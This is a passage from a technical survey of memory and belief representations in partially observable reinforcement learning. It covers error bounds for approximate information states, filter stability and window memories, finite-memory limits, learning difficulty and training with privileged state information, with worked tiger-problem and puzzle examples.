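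Copying provides no such protection, because the copied answers did not depend on the nuisance evidence. A network trained by copying earned almost the same reward as one trained with β = 1, about 0.69 each. But the nuisance belief kept only 15% of its original effect on the choice in the copying network, while it kept its full effect in the network trained with β = 1. Reward alone therefore doesn't show whether a network still uses part of a belief.

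Without the penalty, the reward doesn't determine how a network chooses between equally good answers. The small transformers in the main world settled on one token per class, whatever the history. Two Qwen3 language models on a version of the same task instead exaggerated their original preferences by a factor of ten to twenty. With the penalty, both kinds of network returned to their original preferences, though one language model took thousands of steps when the penalty was weak.

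The recurrent networks provide the best evidence on updating. After training by copying in the main world, they almost stopped using the part of the nuisance belief that was relevant only to later tokens to update their state, although a probe could still read about half of it. In another world, the observations mixed the two variables, much as the lamps mix the tiger's side with the wiring. There, the networks' updates still used the nuisance belief at 75% to 113% of the original level after every kind of further training. Although the reward never depended on the nuisance variable, future beliefs about the task variable did.

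The recurrent agents that Lambrechts and colleagues trained on reward from the start did lose information about irrelevant variables. Li and colleagues used networks that had already learned the full belief and whose choices did not affect what they observed next, so that study is better evidence about retraining a trained predictor than about an agent that learns what to remember while it acts.

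### Should an agent remember more than its task requires?

The main reason to keep a fuller belief is that goals change, as in the earlier example of a prize for guessing whether a coin is fair. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) requires a good world model to recover all the information that the observations provide about the state, so that one model can serve different tasks.

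To measure how hard it is to change tasks, Li and colleagues froze their networks and trained a new linear output to report the nuisance variable. This took 154 to 244 steps with the original networks and 233 to 432 after training with the penalty. After copying, 2,000 steps were not enough. In some networks the nuisance belief could still be read almost perfectly, but its variance was so small that the new output learned no faster than with an untrained network.

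A model tailored to particular policies can also fail when the policy changes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model was less accurate for policies it was not trained on, which limited how much planning could improve on the current policy. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem by favouring actions that are already likely under the current policy, where the model is more accurate.

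An agent that must be ready for every possible goal can't leave out much, because in the theory of value equivalence, each additional policy or value function can rule out more models. With four states and two actions, a transition model has 24 free numbers. If its updates must be right for two sufficiently different policies and four independent value functions, only the true transition model remains.

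Few agents need to be ready for everything, however, and Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, show that even an unlimited family of goals may require very little. Suppose a robot can push a puck in one of two ways, and its cost is the squared distance from where the puck stops to a goal g, which could be any point on a table. Let m_A be the average stopping point after push A and v_A the average squared distance of that point from the origin, and define m_B and v_B in the same way. The expected cost of A minus that of B is

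(v_A − v_B) − 2g · (m_A − m_B).

The first bracket is one number and the second is a pair of coordinates. These three numbers determine the better push for every goal on the table, however complicated the hidden state is.

For example, suppose push A moves the puck two units to the right on average, with a variance of 1, and push B leaves it at the origin. For a goal x units to the right, the expected squared distance from the goal after push A minus that after push B is 5 − 4x. Push A is therefore better only if x is above 1.25, whereas the threshold would be 1 if its outcome were certain. This analysis covers a single choice between two actions, and the three numbers may not contain enough information to update them when new evidence arrives.

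The case for compression is that capacity is limited. Suppose a latent state has room for either the last growl or the last radio sound, but not both. Remembering the growl reduces the expected log loss on the next growl by 0.13 nats, while remembering the radio sound reduces the expected log loss on the next radio sound by 0.22 nats. Training on observations alone would lead the state to keep the radio sound, and the agent would never be sure enough to open a door. Grimm and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that when the choice of models is limited, the one that best fits the observed transitions may be wrong for planning, even if another available model would be exactly right.

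Ni and colleagues' experiments support both sides. As they added more random numbers, up to 256, to the observations of simulated walking bodies, agents that had to predict their observations got worse faster than agents that predicted their own next latent state. But agents that learned only from reward did worse than either, although they didn't have to predict the noise. In 20 grid tasks with clean observations and rare rewards, the agents that predicted observations did best. Predicting details that a task doesn't require can therefore help an agent learn the details it needs, as long as the extra details are not mostly noise.

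Whether an agent can safely forget a fact also depends on whether it can relearn that fact later. If the radio is still playing, an agent that needs to know the station can listen for a few more steps. If the agent had only one glimpse of the wires, it should remember them even if no current reward depends on them.

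## How much does a limited memory cost?

An agent may know exactly which facts it should remember and still not have room for them. A belief over n hidden states takes n − 1 numbers, since the last probability follows from the others. For the house with 20 hidden facts, that is about a million numbers, and with 40 facts it would be about a trillion. Storing a separate probability for each fact would take only 20 or 40 numbers, but it can lose essential information, as in the lamp problem.

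Even when the states, observations and actions are finite, there are uncountably many possible beliefs (Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel, 2025, *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces*). Rounding the probabilities makes the number finite, but it still grows quickly with the number of states. If every probability must be a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs over two states, 92,378 over ten and about 20 million over twenty. An agent that could compute its belief might therefore still have no practical way to work out what to do.

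### Why exact planning is out of reach

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with hidden state over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input and unlimited time. Madani and colleagues later proved that over an unlimited number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given expected reward.

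The second result concerns exact answers. With discounting, an agent can ignore everything beyond some distant step at a small, known loss, so it can always plan over a finite number of steps instead. The first problem remains even if the agent accepts a slightly worse policy. According to *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022), even getting within a fixed margin of the best reward is PSPACE-hard.

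The best policy may also be too large to write down. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that some POMDPs have no best policy with a short description, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists think are different are the same. Golowich and colleagues extended this result to approximately best policies under a similar assumption. A trained network is a description of a policy, so if that assumption holds, networks of moderate size cannot do well on every POMDP, however well they are trained.

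These are worst cases. Golowich and colleagues found that in the hard problems constructed for the simpler of the 1987 proofs, the agent receives no information about the hidden state. Most agents receive some, so the loss from a limited memory depends on the problem and on what the memory keeps.

### From prediction errors to lost reward

An information state predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. Subramanian and colleagues ask what happens when it does both only approximately. Let r̃ and P̃ be the predictions that the agent's model makes from the summary z_t. Suppose that for every history and action,

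|E[r_t | h_t, a_t] − r̃(z_t, a_t)| ≤ ε

d( P(z_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), P̃(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) ) ≤ δ.

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. If there are only two possible next summaries, and one has probability 0.80 under the model and 0.83 given the full history, the distance is 0.03.

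The agent plans with its model and arrives at a value Ṽ(z) for each summary. Let ρ be the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. In the form given by Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, the theorem says that

|V*(h_t) − Ṽ(z_t)| ≤ (ε + γδρ) / (1 − γ),

and that the resulting policy falls short of the best policy with full memory by at most twice this amount. Sinha and Mahajan let the distance run from 0 to 2 and halve ρ, which gives the same bound. With other distances, ρ measures how steeply the values change from one summary to a nearby one.

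To see where the formula comes from, let e be the largest error in any value. The model can mispredict the immediate reward by at most ε. It can also expect the wrong mix of next summaries, which changes the average next value by at most δρ, and the next values can themselves be wrong by up to e. The errors about the next step count only γ times as much, so

e ≤ ε + γδρ + γe,

and solving for e gives the bound. The policy can lose twice as much because the model may underrate the best policy by this amount and overrate its own policy by the same amount.

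Suppose an agent plays one of two slot machines at every step. One machine wins 70% of the time and the other 60%, a win is worth 1, and a sign at the entrance shows which machine is better. An agent with no memory forgets the sign and predicts 0.65 for both machines. Its ε is 0.05, and its δ is 0 because its summary never changes. With γ = 0.9, the theorem limits the error in value to 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 and the loss to 1. This example reaches both limits. An agent that remembers the sign can expect 0.7/0.1 = 7, while the forgetful agent's model predicts 6.5, an error of 0.5. If the forgetful agent settles on the worse machine, it earns 6 on average, a loss of 1.

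The loss is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose instead that the sign shows whether the left machine wins 70% or 60% of the time, and the right machine always wins 10%. Forgetting the sign still gives an ε of 0.05, so the theorem again allows a loss of 1. But the agent loses nothing, because the left machine is better either way.

Errors in δ increase the bound more, since ρ multiplies them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both values and ρ can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). When ρ is that large and ε and δ are equal, the bound becomes ε/(1 − γ)², so making the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), ten times longer can make the bound a hundred times larger.

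Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, tighten the bound for rewards that are never negative. The older argument adds the cost of expecting the wrong summary to the full error in that summary's value. But the two can't both be at their largest, because no value lies outside the range from 0 to M = R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward. Their argument gives

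e ≤ ε + γδM + γ(1 − δ/2)e,

and therefore

e ≤ (ε + γδM) / (1 − γ + γδ/2).

The final formula in their appendix differs slightly and does not quite follow from this inequality, so the figures below use the inequality itself.

| Discount factor γ | ε and δ | Older bound on the error in value | Tighter bound | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 10 | 9.5 | 100 |
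| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 67 | 100 |

In the last row, the older bound is uninformative because no value can be wrong by more than 100. The tighter bound limits the error in value to 67, but twice 67 is more than 100, so it guarantees nothing about the policy. For an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead, errors of 1% at each step are already too large for either bound to give a useful policy guarantee.

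The theorem's conditions are also strict because ε and δ must hold for every possible history at a given time, including very unlikely ones. They are less strict about when errors occur. Sinha and Mahajan use a separate ε and δ for each time step and average them with weights that fall by a factor of γ per step, so a summary that gets worse late in a task does less harm.

The two errors are still useful as training targets. Seyedsalehi and colleagues added penalties for them to the training of an agent that learns action values with a recurrent network. The agent did better than R2D2, a strong agent of the same kind, and its performance during training was strongly correlated with the penalties. Anjarlekar and colleagues object that an earlier method of this sort does not optimise what the theorem requires. The usual training reduces a network's average error over the histories it is trained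 on, which can leave large errors on rare ones.

### When old evidence stops mattering

The simplest lossy memory is a window of recent observations and actions. It works well if older evidence would have barely changed the agent's current belief. If two agents start with different beliefs but soon agree after receiving the same observations, then whatever made them differ at the start no longer matters. Control theorists call this property filter stability.

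Change in the world is one cause of stability. Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 at every step. The prediction step then turns a belief p into 0.1 + 0.8p, so the gap between any two beliefs shrinks by 20% before the agents hear anything. Boyen and Koller used this effect in 1998 to justify compressing a belief after every update, for instance into separate probabilities for each fact. They showed that if each compression adds at most e to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true belief, the expected divergence never exceeds e divided by a mixing rate, which measures how quickly the world's state stops depending on its past. The rate in this example is 0.2, so the expected divergence is at most 5e.

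In the lamp problem, neither the tiger nor the wiring changes, so the mixing rate is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. This fits the earlier calculation, in which separate probabilities lost all the information from the lamp.

Beliefs can also be compressed because an agent holds only some of the possible ones in practice. In the early 2000s, Roy and Gordon compressed the beliefs of mobile robots, which usually assign high probability to only a few places at once. A short list of numbers can describe such beliefs well even when the map has thousands of positions.

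Informative observations are the other cause of stability, and they work even if the world never changes. Golowich and colleagues measure how informative observations are with a number α, called observability. Observations have observability α if the predictions from any two beliefs are at least α times as far apart as the beliefs themselves. For the growls, α is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. For a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, α is 0.5.

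Suppose one agent starts with the correct belief and another gives all S states equal odds. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t observations, the expected total variation distance between their beliefs is at most

(S/2)(1 − α⁴)^t.

For an agent that keeps listening for the tiger, this is 0.76^t. After 17 growls, the expected gap is below 0.01, so a window of 17 growls is nearly as good as a complete record. If hearing is 65% accurate, α is 0.3 and guaranteeing the same gap takes 567 growls. The bound is conservative, but it shows how quickly the required window grows as the evidence weakens.

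The theorem concerns the average gap because a single surprising observation can widen the gap between two beliefs. If one agent believes with probability 0.03 that the tiger is on the left and another with probability 0.15, a growl from the left raises these probabilities to 0.15 and 0.50, and the gap grows from 0.12 to 0.35.

This result lets an agent plan over windows instead of beliefs. Golowich and colleagues give a method that finds a near-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They also prove, under a standard assumption, that no method can do much better. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) builds on the same result to learn a policy when the agent doesn't know the model.

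The condition is strict, though, because any two different beliefs, not just any two states, must predict different observations. In the coin example, a single flip has different probabilities for each of the three coins, but the two agents with different beliefs make the same prediction, so α is zero. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when only pairs of states are distinguishable. α is also zero if two states always look the same, as the blank squares in the corridor do. The theorem therefore covers noisy sensors but not objects that are out of view.

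Anjarlekar and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every update shrinks the gap between any two beliefs by at least a fixed fraction. The growls violate this assumption, as the surprising growl showed. Where it holds, the error in value shrinks roughly exponentially with the length of the window. If each update shrinks the gap by at least 20%, γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 1, their bound on the error is 2.1 for a window of 20 steps and 0.03 for one of 40. The number of possible windows also grows exponentially with their length. With three actions and two observations, storing a window of 20 steps takes 52 bits, and storing one of 40 takes 103.

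Kara and colleagues extend the theory to continuous observations, such as distances or camera readings. Their agent sorts each observation into one of finitely many bins, then keeps a window of the most recent bins. Both steps lose some information, and Kara and colleagues bound the combined loss.

In *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, Mintae Kim (2026) measured the effect of window length in a simulation where exact beliefs are available. An object moves along a line, and the controller sees its position but not its speed. As the window grew from 0 to 100 steps, the error in the belief fell roughly exponentially, and the error in the estimated cost fell in proportion. However, the controller always used the exact belief, and Kim used the windowed belief only to calculate the cost. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a controller with a limited window would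 perform.

Mintae Kim also proves that a window may need to include past actions, as in the earlier problem where only the last action reveals which of two identical-looking states the agent is in.

### A clue that appears only once

Windows fail in a different way when a clue appears once and matters much later. Suppose the code at the start of the corridor is a single digit, 0 or 1, and the keypad is 60 steps away. Nothing in between hints at the digit.

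| How far back the window reaches | Growls: bound on the expected error in the belief | Code: error in the belief at the keypad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 20 steps | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| 59 steps | below 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 60 steps | below 0.000001 | 0 |

Each additional step of memory helps less than the last with the growls, but with the code, the first 59 steps don't help at all and the sixtieth provides the entire benefit. An agent that doubled its window from 10 steps to 20 and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that memory was useless for the code task.

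A window is also a wasteful way to keep the digit. If each step of the corridor offers two actions and four possible observations, storing a window of 60 steps takes 180 bits. A recurrent memory needs only one bit for the digit, provided it can hold that bit unchanged until the keypad.

### What a few bits can do

In 1970, Hellman and Cover worked out how accurate a memory with m states can become if it has to decide between two possibilities and can collect evidence forever. In the tiger problem, this means that the agent listens without penalty and the tiger never moves. If the two sides are equally likely at the start, the lowest error the memory can approach is

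1 / (1 + (0.85/0.15)^(m−1)).

| Memory states | Bits | Lowest error with 85% accurate growls | Lowest error with 65% accurate growls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.030 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0055 | 0.135 |

An agent with an exact belief would approach certainty in every row. When growls are 85% accurate, an agent that counts them all has an error of 0.027 after five growls and 0.0056 after nine. An agent that listens forever with a four-state memory is therefore about as accurate as one that counts nine growls.

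A two-state memory can do no better than record the latest growl, which is wrong 15% of the time. A third state, between "left" and "right", can represent "undecided". Suppose each growl moves the memory one step towards the side the growl came from, unless the memory is already at that end. If the tiger is on the left, the memory is at "left" 83% of the time, "undecided" 15% and "right" 3%. An agent that guesses when the memory is at "undecided" is wrong about 10% of the time.

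The memory's error can get close to 0.03 if some of its moves are random. Suppose that when it is at "left" or "right" and a growl comes from the other side, it moves to "undecided" with a probability of only 0.01. It is then almost never undecided, but it still spends 32 times as long at the correct end as at the wrong one, and its error falls to 0.031. Smaller probabilities bring the error closer to 0.030 without ever reaching it. But they also make the memory slower. Even at 0.01, a memory that starts at the wrong end takes about 118 growls on average to leave it.

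The agent's error depends on how it uses its bits as well as how many it has. Remembering the last two growls also takes two bits. If the growls agree, the agent follows them, and if they disagree, it guesses. Its error is 0.15² + 0.255/2 = 0.15, the same as with a single growl, while the best two-bit memory can approach 0.0055.

The limit depends on how strong the evidence from a single observation can be. If the agent sometimes heard a particular sound when the tiger was on the left and never when it was on the right, two memory states would eventually be enough for certainty, because the memory could switch to "left" at that sound and stay there.

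### When a coin or a clock helps

An agent with an exact belief can always use a fixed rule that assigns one action to each belief. An agent with a lossy memory, or none at all, may do better by choosing actions at random or by changing its rule over time. Sinha and Mahajan give an example of each.

In the first example, an agent moves along an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives −1 and sends it back to the start. Each cell has one of two colours, but the agent can't tell from the colour which action is right. The correct sequence of actions never changes, so an agent that knows the time can follow it from memory and earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 when γ is 0.9. The best fixed rule based on colour repeatedly makes two correct moves and then a mistake, for a total of about 4.0. Letting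 the rule choose actions at random gave almost no improvement in simulations, so the agent needs a clock to do much better.

The second example has three hidden states and no observations. One action always gives a reward of −0.5, and the other gives −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state. The best rule that stays the same over time picks the first action with a probability of about 0.39.

An agent with limited memory does not need to randomize if its rules can change over time. This is true in tasks of fixed length, and Sinha and Mahajan prove it for endless tasks and any memory with finitely many states. They imagine a designer who chooses all the agent's rules in advance and never sees what happens. The designer can keep a joint belief about the hidden state and the agent's memory. As in an ordinary POMDP, the value function is convex in this belief. The value of the designer's next rule is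 therefore convex in the rule's probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible rules, where each memory state leads to one definite action.

Sinha and Mahajan compare an agent with a lossy memory to a team whose members cannot share everything they know. The agent's earlier self had information its present self lacks, so the two have to coordinate through a plan.

The bound on lost reward also limits how much a policy can gain by randomizing its actions or keeping track of time. No policy can beat the best policy with full memory, and the fixed policy computed from an approximate information state comes within 2(ε + γδρ)/(1 − γ) of it. If the errors ε and δ are both small, randomizing or tracking time can add little reward.

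With a lossy memory, what an agent learns also depends on how it behaves while learning. Sinha and Mahajan show this for Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values by trial and error. In the earlier example of two identical-looking states, the right action is always the one the agent did not take last. If a memoryless agent explores by choosing A 80% of the time, it is usually in the state where A is wrong. It will learn that the average reward per step is −0.6 for A and 0.6 for B. If it then always chooses B, its reward will be −1 at every step after the first.

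## How does limited data distort a learned belief?

A latent state large enough to hold the exact belief can still be wrong, because the network has to learn the update rule from finite experience. Suppose again that the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at every step. The belief is a single number, so capacity isn't the problem. A learner that doesn't know the rate watches the tiger for 20 steps and counts the changes. It will see two on average, but it has a 27% chance of seeing only one, which gives an estimated rate of 0.05, and a 12% chance of seeing none.

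The tiger then disappears from view on the left, and for a while the agent hears nothing.

| Steps since the tiger was seen on the left | Correct belief that it is there | Belief of a learner that saw one change | Belief of a learner that saw no changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1 |

For the learner that saw one change, the error grows from 0.05 after one step to 0.13 after five, because each update starts from a belief that is already too confident. The error later shrinks as the learner's belief and the correct one both approach 0.5. The learner that saw no changes remains certain at every step.

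A growl with 85% accuracy after five silent steps reduces the first learner's error from 0.13 to 0.08 on average. Growls can't help the learner that saw no changes, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. They can also mislead a learner that has misjudged their accuracy. In the original problem, where the tiger doesn't move, suppose hearing is 65% accurate but the learner has estimated 85%. After two growls from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 when it should be 0.78. It then opens the right-hand door, which has an expected reward of −14.7.

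Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, prove a limit on how such errors accumulate. Averaged over histories, the error in a model's predictions is at most √S/α times the sum of its errors in the starting belief and in every update so far, where S is the number of hidden states and α measures how much the observations reveal. With two states, the factor √S/α is 2.0 when growls are 85% accurate and 4.7 when they are 65% accurate.

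New observations are most useful when the update rule is right and only the starting belief is wrong. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, consider a sensor that fails to identify the state a small fraction δ of the time. Each new observation multiplies their bound on the expected error by √(8δ), or about 0.28 when δ is 0.01. The result requires a starting belief that does not rule out any possible state.

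### The combination lock

The learner above could see the tiger while counting, but most learners never see the hidden state, so the amount of experience they need can grow exponentially. The standard worst case is a combination lock. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) credits this example to Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) and to Jin and colleagues.

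The lock has two hidden states, good and bad, and starts in the good one. At each step, exactly one action keeps it there. Any other action moves it to the bad state, where it stays until the end of the episode. Both states look the same until the last step, when the agent gets a reward of 1 if the lock is still in the good state.

With four actions and ten steps there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and only one works. After a failed attempt, the agent can rule out that sequence but can't tell which action was wrong. It needs 524,288 attempts to have an even chance of finding the combination. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of attempts as the number of steps increases. In their version the agent sees one of two symbols at random at each step, so even varied observations may contain no information about the state.

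The lock is hard because the agent has to find the combination, not because it has to remember much. An agent that knows the combination only has to track the time step, and it always knows which state the lock is in. Training a world model to predict observations doesn't help find the combination, because until the first success, all the untried combinations fit the data equally well.

### Conditions that make learning feasible

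Liu and colleagues exclude the lock by requiring observations to reveal at least a little about the state. Their condition is very similar to Golowich and colleagues' observability, but they define α as the smallest singular value of the observation model. This α has the same values as before for the growls and is 0 for the lock.

When α is above zero, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with 1/α, the length of an episode, and the numbers of states, actions and observations. The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. From these, it picks the model whose best policy has the highest predicted reward, runs that policy, and adds the results to the data. If the policy earns less than predicted, the new data are evidence against that model.

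This reduces the experience needed, but finding the most promising model remains computationally intractable. Liu and colleagues prove that in some environments, the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to 1/α as observations become less informative, until it reaches the exponential number that the lock requires.

Some hidden states can be told apart only over several steps, as in the earlier coin example, which needed two flips. Liu and colleagues extend their result to states that take m steps to distinguish, but the amount of data required grows exponentially with m, and they prove that some problems do need that much. The guarantee is therefore weak for long memories. If a fact affects nothing the agent observes for 60 steps, the bound is about as bad as for a lock of that length, although a plain corridor may be much easier to learn than the worst case.

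A learner that finds out the hidden states after each episode doesn't need revealing observations. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a data centre that must schedule a job without knowing how long it will run, but finds out when the job ends. In the lock example, such a learner would see at which step it left the good state, so it could work out the combination one action at a time, with at most 30 failed attempts.

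For X hidden states, Y observations, A actions and episodes of H steps, Lee and colleagues' algorithm comes within ε of the best expected total reward after at most about

(XYH⁵ + XAH⁴) / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on how revealing the observations are. The algorithm still has to solve the hard problem of finding the best policy for each model it learns.

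### What recordings cannot settle

So far the learner has chosen its own actions, but many world models learn from recordings of someone else acting. This creates a problem that more data can't solve. As noted earlier, an agent's own choice of actions is no evidence about the hidden state, but the actions of someone who can see that state are evidence about it.

Suppose the recorded actor can see the tiger. Before opening a door, the actor takes a few steps, each towards the safe door with probability 0.9 and otherwise towards the tiger. A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that after one step to the right, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.9.

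Now the model acts in the actor's place, without observing where the tiger is. It picks its first step at random and goes right. If it updates on this step as if the actor had taken it, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It then predicts another step to the right with probability 0.82, and if it takes one, its belief rises to 0.99. With that belief, it calculates an expected reward of 8.7 for opening the right-hand door. The true expected reward is still −45, because neither step depended on where the tiger is.

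Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to use different updates for actions that the model observes and actions that it chooses. If s is a hidden fact, such as the side the tiger is on, the update after watching an informed actor take action a and then seeing observation o is

p(s | a, o) ∝ p(s) p(a | s) p(o | s, a).

When the model chooses the action itself, without knowing s, the update is

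p(s | do(a), o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s, a).

The "do" marks an intervention, an action chosen independently of s. The factor p(a | s) drops out, so the model learns about s from the action's effects but not from the choice of action.

A learner can't tell from recordings alone which update is right. In Ortega and colleagues' main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. If the prize instead appeared in whichever box someone opened first, the recordings would be identical, with a prize every time. But a learner choosing at random would win only half the time in the expert's world and every time in the other. The learner could tell the two worlds apart with a few experiments, since five random choices in a row would all win with a probability of only 1/32 in the expert's world.

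The delusion does not arise if the observations contain everything relevant that the actor knew. A model trained on recorded video games is therefore fairly safe from it if the players saw only the recorded screen, and less safe if they also had a map open on another screen.

### Why memory is slow to learn

Even complete recordings may teach memory poorly if training cuts them into short chunks. As with PlaNet, a network can't learn to connect a code with a keypad if the two never appear in the same chunk, and even a delay shorter than a chunk reduces the number of useful examples. Suppose training cuts the recordings at random points into 50-step chunks, and the keypad comes 40 steps after the code. In a chunk that contains the keypad, it is equally likely to be at any of the 50 positions, but the chunk also contains the code only if the keypad is in the last ten. So only a fifth of the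 chunks with a keypad can teach the network to remember the code.

Rare delays make this worse. If one episode in a hundred has a 40-step delay, 10,000 episodes contain about 100 such delays and about 20 useful examples. Failing on these cases would barely change the average loss. Some training methods pass the latent state from the end of one chunk to the start of the next. The network can then use whatever that state happens to contain, but an error at the keypad still can't change how the network processed the code in an earlier chunk.

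Sparse reward is a weak training signal for a different reason. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which an agent may open one of three boxes, only one of which contains a reward of 1. The agent can ask a sphinx which box is right, but asking deducts 0.2 from its reward, and the answer stays visible for only one step. An agent that asks once and remembers the answer earns 0.8, and one that guesses without asking earns 0.33 on average. An agent that asks but hasn't yet learned to use the answer averages only 0.13. An agent trained on reward therefore tends to stop asking, and then it has no answers from which to learn to remember.

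Predicting the next observation or reward doesn't help much either, since the answer matters only when the agent opens a box several steps later. But if the network has to predict the hidden state, the answer immediately reduces its log loss for the right box from ln 3 (1.10 nats) to zero.

### Training with the true state

Wang and colleagues use this signal in an agent called Believer, which has access to the hidden state only during training. In the first phase, an encoder learns a compact description of the state from data that an agent collected by acting at random. A penalty on the amount of information in the description makes the encoder leave out whatever the agent can already observe, so in the sphinx game it needs to describe only the right box. In the second phase, a recurrent network learns to predict a probability distribution over these descriptions from the history. Finally,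 reinforcement learning trains a policy that receives the current observation and a set of samples from the predicted distribution.

Believer did better than the other methods in all five test environments. Every method learned to use the sphinx's answer when asking carried no penalty, but only Believer did when the penalty was 0.3. In a version that described each state with just two numbers, the samples formed a separate cluster for each box if the agent had asked, and were spread over all three clusters if it hadn't, as they should be for a belief. The compact description was essential in the sphinx game because a network that has to predict an image of the whole state can get most of the pixels right without knowing which box holds the reward.

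In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024) train the update rule more directly. Their Wasserstein Belief Updater uses the true states to learn a simpler latent model of the environment, with its own transition and observation probabilities. An exact filter for this model would have to sum over all the latent states, which is too slow, so a second network learns to approximate each filter update from the last belief, the action and the new observation. This network represents the belief with a normalizing flow, a flexible distribution that can have several peaks.

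The network learns one update at a time, so training doesn't have to send errors back through a long sequence, and a clue and its consequence don't need to appear in the same training chunk. Avalos and colleagues prove that if the latent model and the learned updates are accurate enough, the resulting beliefs can be used to learn the best policy's values. In their experiments, the agent learned useful summaries of its history without a recurrent network. Small errors can still accumulate when each update starts from the network's previous output.

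*Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden information to train Dreamer's world model. An earlier version, the Informed Dreamer, had to reconstruct the hidden information from its code, but its encoder received only the observation. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side and the observation contains no clue, the best reconstruction is an average, with the tiger halfway between the doors. The new version adds a second encoder that also receives the hidden information during training. The prior learns to predict this encoder's code from the history, so the prior becomes an approximate belief about the hidden information. The ordinary encoder, which the agent uses after training, learns to match the prior.

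The new version did at least as well as both the original Dreamer and the Informed Dreamer in all but four of the test environments, and took about 20% longer to train. Scaffolder, a competing method with two world models, took roughly 80% to 120% longer.

A simpler approach is to train an expert that sees the state and have the agent imitate it. This fails in the tiger problem because the expert opens the safe door at once and never listens. An agent that copies it without seeing the tiger opens a door at random, for an expected reward of −45. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that imitation can fail even when observations are informative. It also proves that imitation is efficient if, roughly, an agent that becomes certain of the state stays certain.

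Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking tasks are consistent with this. Without motor noise, agents that imitated an expert and received its corrections as they acted learned faster and performed better than agents that learned by reinforcement from observations alone. As random motor noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook imitation. Without noise, successive observations can determine the state. Noise keeps making the state uncertain again, and an expert that always sees the state doesn't show how to act under that uncertainty.

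Developers can also give the true state only to the critic, the network that judges the agent's actions during training. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) prove that, for a simple linear version, this removes the error terms that aliasing adds to their bound on learning. But the policy still acts from the same memory, so a better critic can't restore a distinction that the memory has lost. In the sphinx game, an agent with such a critic made some progress at a price of 0.2 but failed at 0.3.

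All of these methods require access to hidden information during training. Avalos and colleagues argue that this is often realistic, because a simulator's memory contains the full state and a laboratory can add extra sensors. But most recordings of everyday life don't include the hidden facts. An agent can also learn the wrong update from a simulator. If simulated growls are 85% accurate and real ones only 65%, the agent will be overconfident, however much simulated data it has. The hidden information doesn't always need to be complete, though. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that a critic given carefully chosen signals about part of the state can match or outperform one given the full state.

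## How do world models keep track of what is out of view?

Suppose a toy car drives behind a wall. The wall hides four spots in a row, and the car comes back into view after the fourth. At each step, the car moves forward one spot with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. An agent watching the wall has just seen the car enter the first spot.

The agent can go on filtering although it sees only the wall, and the car's failure to come out counts as an observation.

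| Steps since the car entered | Spot 1 | Spot 2 | Spot 3 | Spot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
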